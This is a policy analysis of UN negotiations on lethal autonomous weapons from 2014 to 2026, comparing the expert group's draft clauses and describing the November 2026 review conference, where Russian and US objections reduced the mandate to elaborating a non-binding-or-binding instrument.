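States began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014. In 2016, according to Digital Watch, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all parties. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the experts later agreed that states must meet their legal obligations throughout a weapon's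 life cycle. In November 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so states would draft the possible contents of an agreement before deciding whether it would be a treaty.

### Five clauses in three versions

The experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and worked from a draft that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a draft final report of 7 July 2026 and a revision of 3 September. The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date is 4 September because the chair had "stopped the clock".

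The table compares the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, the July 2026 draft as the ICRC described it, and the adopted report. The last column draws on the chair's presentation of the report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (a machine-generated transcript); the deletions listed in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026); and delegates' statements in the final week.

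| Point | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | Prohibits use | Prohibits use (paragraph 32) | Probably keeps the prohibition |
| Predictability and reliability | No requirement | Both must be adequate (paragraph 39) | Drops the requirement |
| Testing | Should include realistic simulations | Must include realistic and variable environments | Asks that people can understand the weapon's effects in different circumstances |
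| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, with four specific measures | "Control and human judgment", with measures |
| Targets | "Military objects" only | Drops this limit | No sign that the limit returned |

The prohibition on unforeseeable effects seems to have remained in the adopted text. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate listed paragraph 32 among those containing the word "must", according to the United Nations transcript. But in the December draft, the prohibition applies only where the law of war already requires users to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

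Delegates did not agree on how much foresight is required. In the related debate on human control, recorded by the United Nations, Singapore said the law requires a forecast of a weapon's expected effects, not perfect prediction. Canada suggested the words "reasonably anticipated". If engineers know only that a drone's failure rate is between 1% and 30%, one ministry could conclude that it can't anticipate the drone's effects, while another could conclude that it anticipates a failure rate of at most 30%.

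The July draft would have made the second answer harder to defend. It required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and it called for traceability and explainability. The draft set no numerical threshold, but each ministry would have had to decide what was adequate and check its weapon against that. According to the United Nations transcript, one delegate welcomed the terms on 2 September because they gave the text "greater legal consistency". Two days later, all four terms had been removed. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text in this and other ways. The ICRC had wanted the requirement and the prohibition to work together, but only the prohibition remains.

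Human Rights Watch also reports that the adopted version removes references to design and development. That matters for a trained weapon because a rule about use binds the commander, who can't change the training pictures or the target classes. Some checks before use remain. The chair told states that the report contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and Türkiye's statement refers to a paragraph on legal reviews.

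The July draft's most useful word on testing was "variable". A drone test held only on dry roads in clear weather may be realistic, but it is not variable. In the presentation, the chair mentions the aim of enabling people to understand the weapon's effects in different circumstances, but not how varied the tests must be.

The argument about human control was partly about word order. Israel objected to "human judgement and control" as a single phrase because readers might take it to mean that somebody must control the weapon continuously. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. Israel and Britain both supported "control and human judgment", and Britain said that human mechanisms are only some of the controls an army needs. The new phrase makes it easier to count a hand-written boundary or timer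 as control. That is reasonable, since a boundary may restrain a drone better than a supervisor watching five screens. It would be bad if a state counted cautious behaviour the neural network had learned as control, but Greece accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise control.

Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this is impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. The ICRC took a position between the two, saying that people must control the weapon's effects in each attack but that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

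Governments also disagreed about whether the specific measures were compulsory. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC answered that the measures were already a minimum, because they set no maximum area or time and required only that a user be able to limit the weapon.

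One of these measures deals directly with learning. Under the December draft, a weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Türkiye's statement refers to a paragraph on mission parameters, so some version of this measure probably survived. It would restrain a weapon that learns during a mission, but not one whose network is fixed during missions, even if engineers retrain it every week.

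The restriction on targets disappeared from the draft before the final week. The ICRC traces the restriction to a draft of May 2025 and interprets "military objects" in the December version as military objectives by nature. During the last session, it asked for the restriction again and joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking for a reference to the number of attacks. Neither the chair's presentation nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions restoring either one.

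Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that the report was well below expectations. A few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, after three years of work on the text. But Austria still thought the report was a solid basis for negotiating a treaty, and so did Human Rights Watch.

### Five days in November

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the dispute to Russia. Observers such as the ICRC and campaign groups favour a treaty but can't vote or block anything.

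The treaty's supporters already had a majority. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and by early September Human Rights Watch put the number at 70 of the 128. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, but that figure includes states merely "open to" a binding instrument, so it is not evidence that 28 more had begun to support negotiations in two months.

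*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a critic of the outcome, is the most detailed account of the week. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol".

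On Friday the supporters began to give way, accepting an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases had been removed by 3:30 a.m. The head of the Russian delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations.

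Only a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" remained. Jurist reports that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will then need to reach consensus again.

The Geneva mandate to "elaborate" an instrument is much less than the majority wanted, as critics say, but a mandate with that wording can lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty five years later. More importantly, however, the cybercrime mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument. The group has moved from listing elements, under its 2023 mandate, to drafting a whole text. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called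 the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called it an "empty agreement".

### Why Russia and the United States object

Russia gave its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. It still considers existing law sufficient and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. It also sees "big advantages" in autonomous weapons and expects them to reduce the harm of war. It found no convincing arguments for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions".

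Russia's statement comes close to directly rejecting the precautionary principle, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Autonomous weapons might reduce harm, but Russia's delegate gave no evidence of this in the statement. If the harm from these weapons is too uncertain to justify a ban, their benefits are also too uncertain to count against one.

The United States wants voluntary norms. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, it argued that states should encourage these technologies rather than stigmatise or ban them, because they could help armies to spare civilians. Its examples included munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves and software that makes commanders more aware of nearby civilians. An army can have most of these benefits without letting a weapon choose its own targets. At the November conference, according to Jurist, the American delegation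 again preferred non-binding norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Voluntary norms have a practical advantage when the technology changes every few months, because governments can revise them faster than a treaty, but governments can also abandon them faster.

Türkiye declared in September that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. It added that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. An outsider would need both, among other things, to check how a network was trained. China supported further development of rules within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

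Austria responded to the claim that existing law is enough by arguing that states interpret that law differently for autonomous weapons, and that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine it. The debate on human control supports Austria's argument, because all the delegations agreed that the law of war applies but disagreed about whether it requires someone to be able to intervene after launch.

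### Majorities and promises elsewhere

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted resolutions titled *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* in December of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The second passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to two days of informal consultations in New York. The third affirms that human rights law and the UN Charter, as well as the law of war, apply to these weapons.

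That is broader than what the experts adopted in Geneva nine months later. Human Rights Watch says the experts' report narrows the scope from all international law to the law of war. The chair described the scope slightly differently, as "international law applicable in armed conflict". The narrower scope would matter if police forces adopted autonomous weapons, because the law of war doesn't cover ordinary policing.

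In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By late 2024 more than fifty states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. The declaration covers all military AI, including software that does not control weapons. It calls for legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, well-defined uses, and rigorous testing within those uses throughout a system's life. It also calls for states to be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

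The declaration is more specific than the Geneva texts about learned behaviour in one respect. For systems that keep learning or that engineers continuously update, it asks states to make sure, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features have not become worse. This covers a drone whose network changes every week. But the declaration provides for no inspections and no consequences for a state that ignores it, and it leaves each government to decide what counts as rigorous.

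### Does any of this bind anyone?

None of these texts creates a legal duty to test, limit or refuse an autonomous weapon. The General Assembly can only make recommendations, the political declaration is a promise, and the November decision commits states to further drafting. The experts' report contains the word "must", but Türkiye put on record that such passages only reflect obligations each state already has. A commentary published by the Lieber Institute similarly concludes that the report does little more than repeat the existing law of war, which already prohibits the use of an indiscriminate drone.

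The report could still have some legal effect. States adopted it by consensus, so a government that later claims it may use a weapon with unforeseeable effects will have to explain why it accepted a text prohibiting such use. Lawyers could also cite the report as evidence of how states read the law, although statements like Türkiye's were meant to weaken that evidence.

A text can be precautionary without being binding. The political declaration is precautionary in the weak sense, because it calls on states to test and monitor their systems before anyone has shown that they cause harm. In the experts' report, the measures on human control and on understanding a weapon's effects are precautionary in the same sense. The prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate goes further, because it makes lack of knowledge a reason to forbid use. The predictability requirement would have gone further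 still, by covering the weapon's functions as well as its effects. Even that requirement would not have met the Wingspread standard, because no clause put the burden of proof on the army.

The November mandate is hard to describe as precautionary. Panama's delegate said in September that states had set up the expert group as a preventive measure, to regulate weapons that would operate without human control. The delegate added that such weapons are now in use. Those who rejected new rules could answer that the Rio Declaration's principle doesn't apply, because they objected that the rules were unnecessary and didn't cite a lack of certainty.

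States that want a treaty sooner have two ways to get round a veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol, and the 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted would be enough. But the parties have always adopted protocols by consensus, so these states would probably face the same veto there. The other way is to negotiate outside the convention. Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people will now have to do this, while Russia calls discussions in other forums counterproductive.

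In 2013 the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a vote, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on the text. Russia never signed that treaty, and the United States signed but did not ratify it. A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted in the same way could include the predictability requirement and the limit on targets that were dropped from the Geneva drafts. It would bind only the states that joined, and these would probably not include Russia or the United States, the two countries that did most to weaken the Geneva texts.
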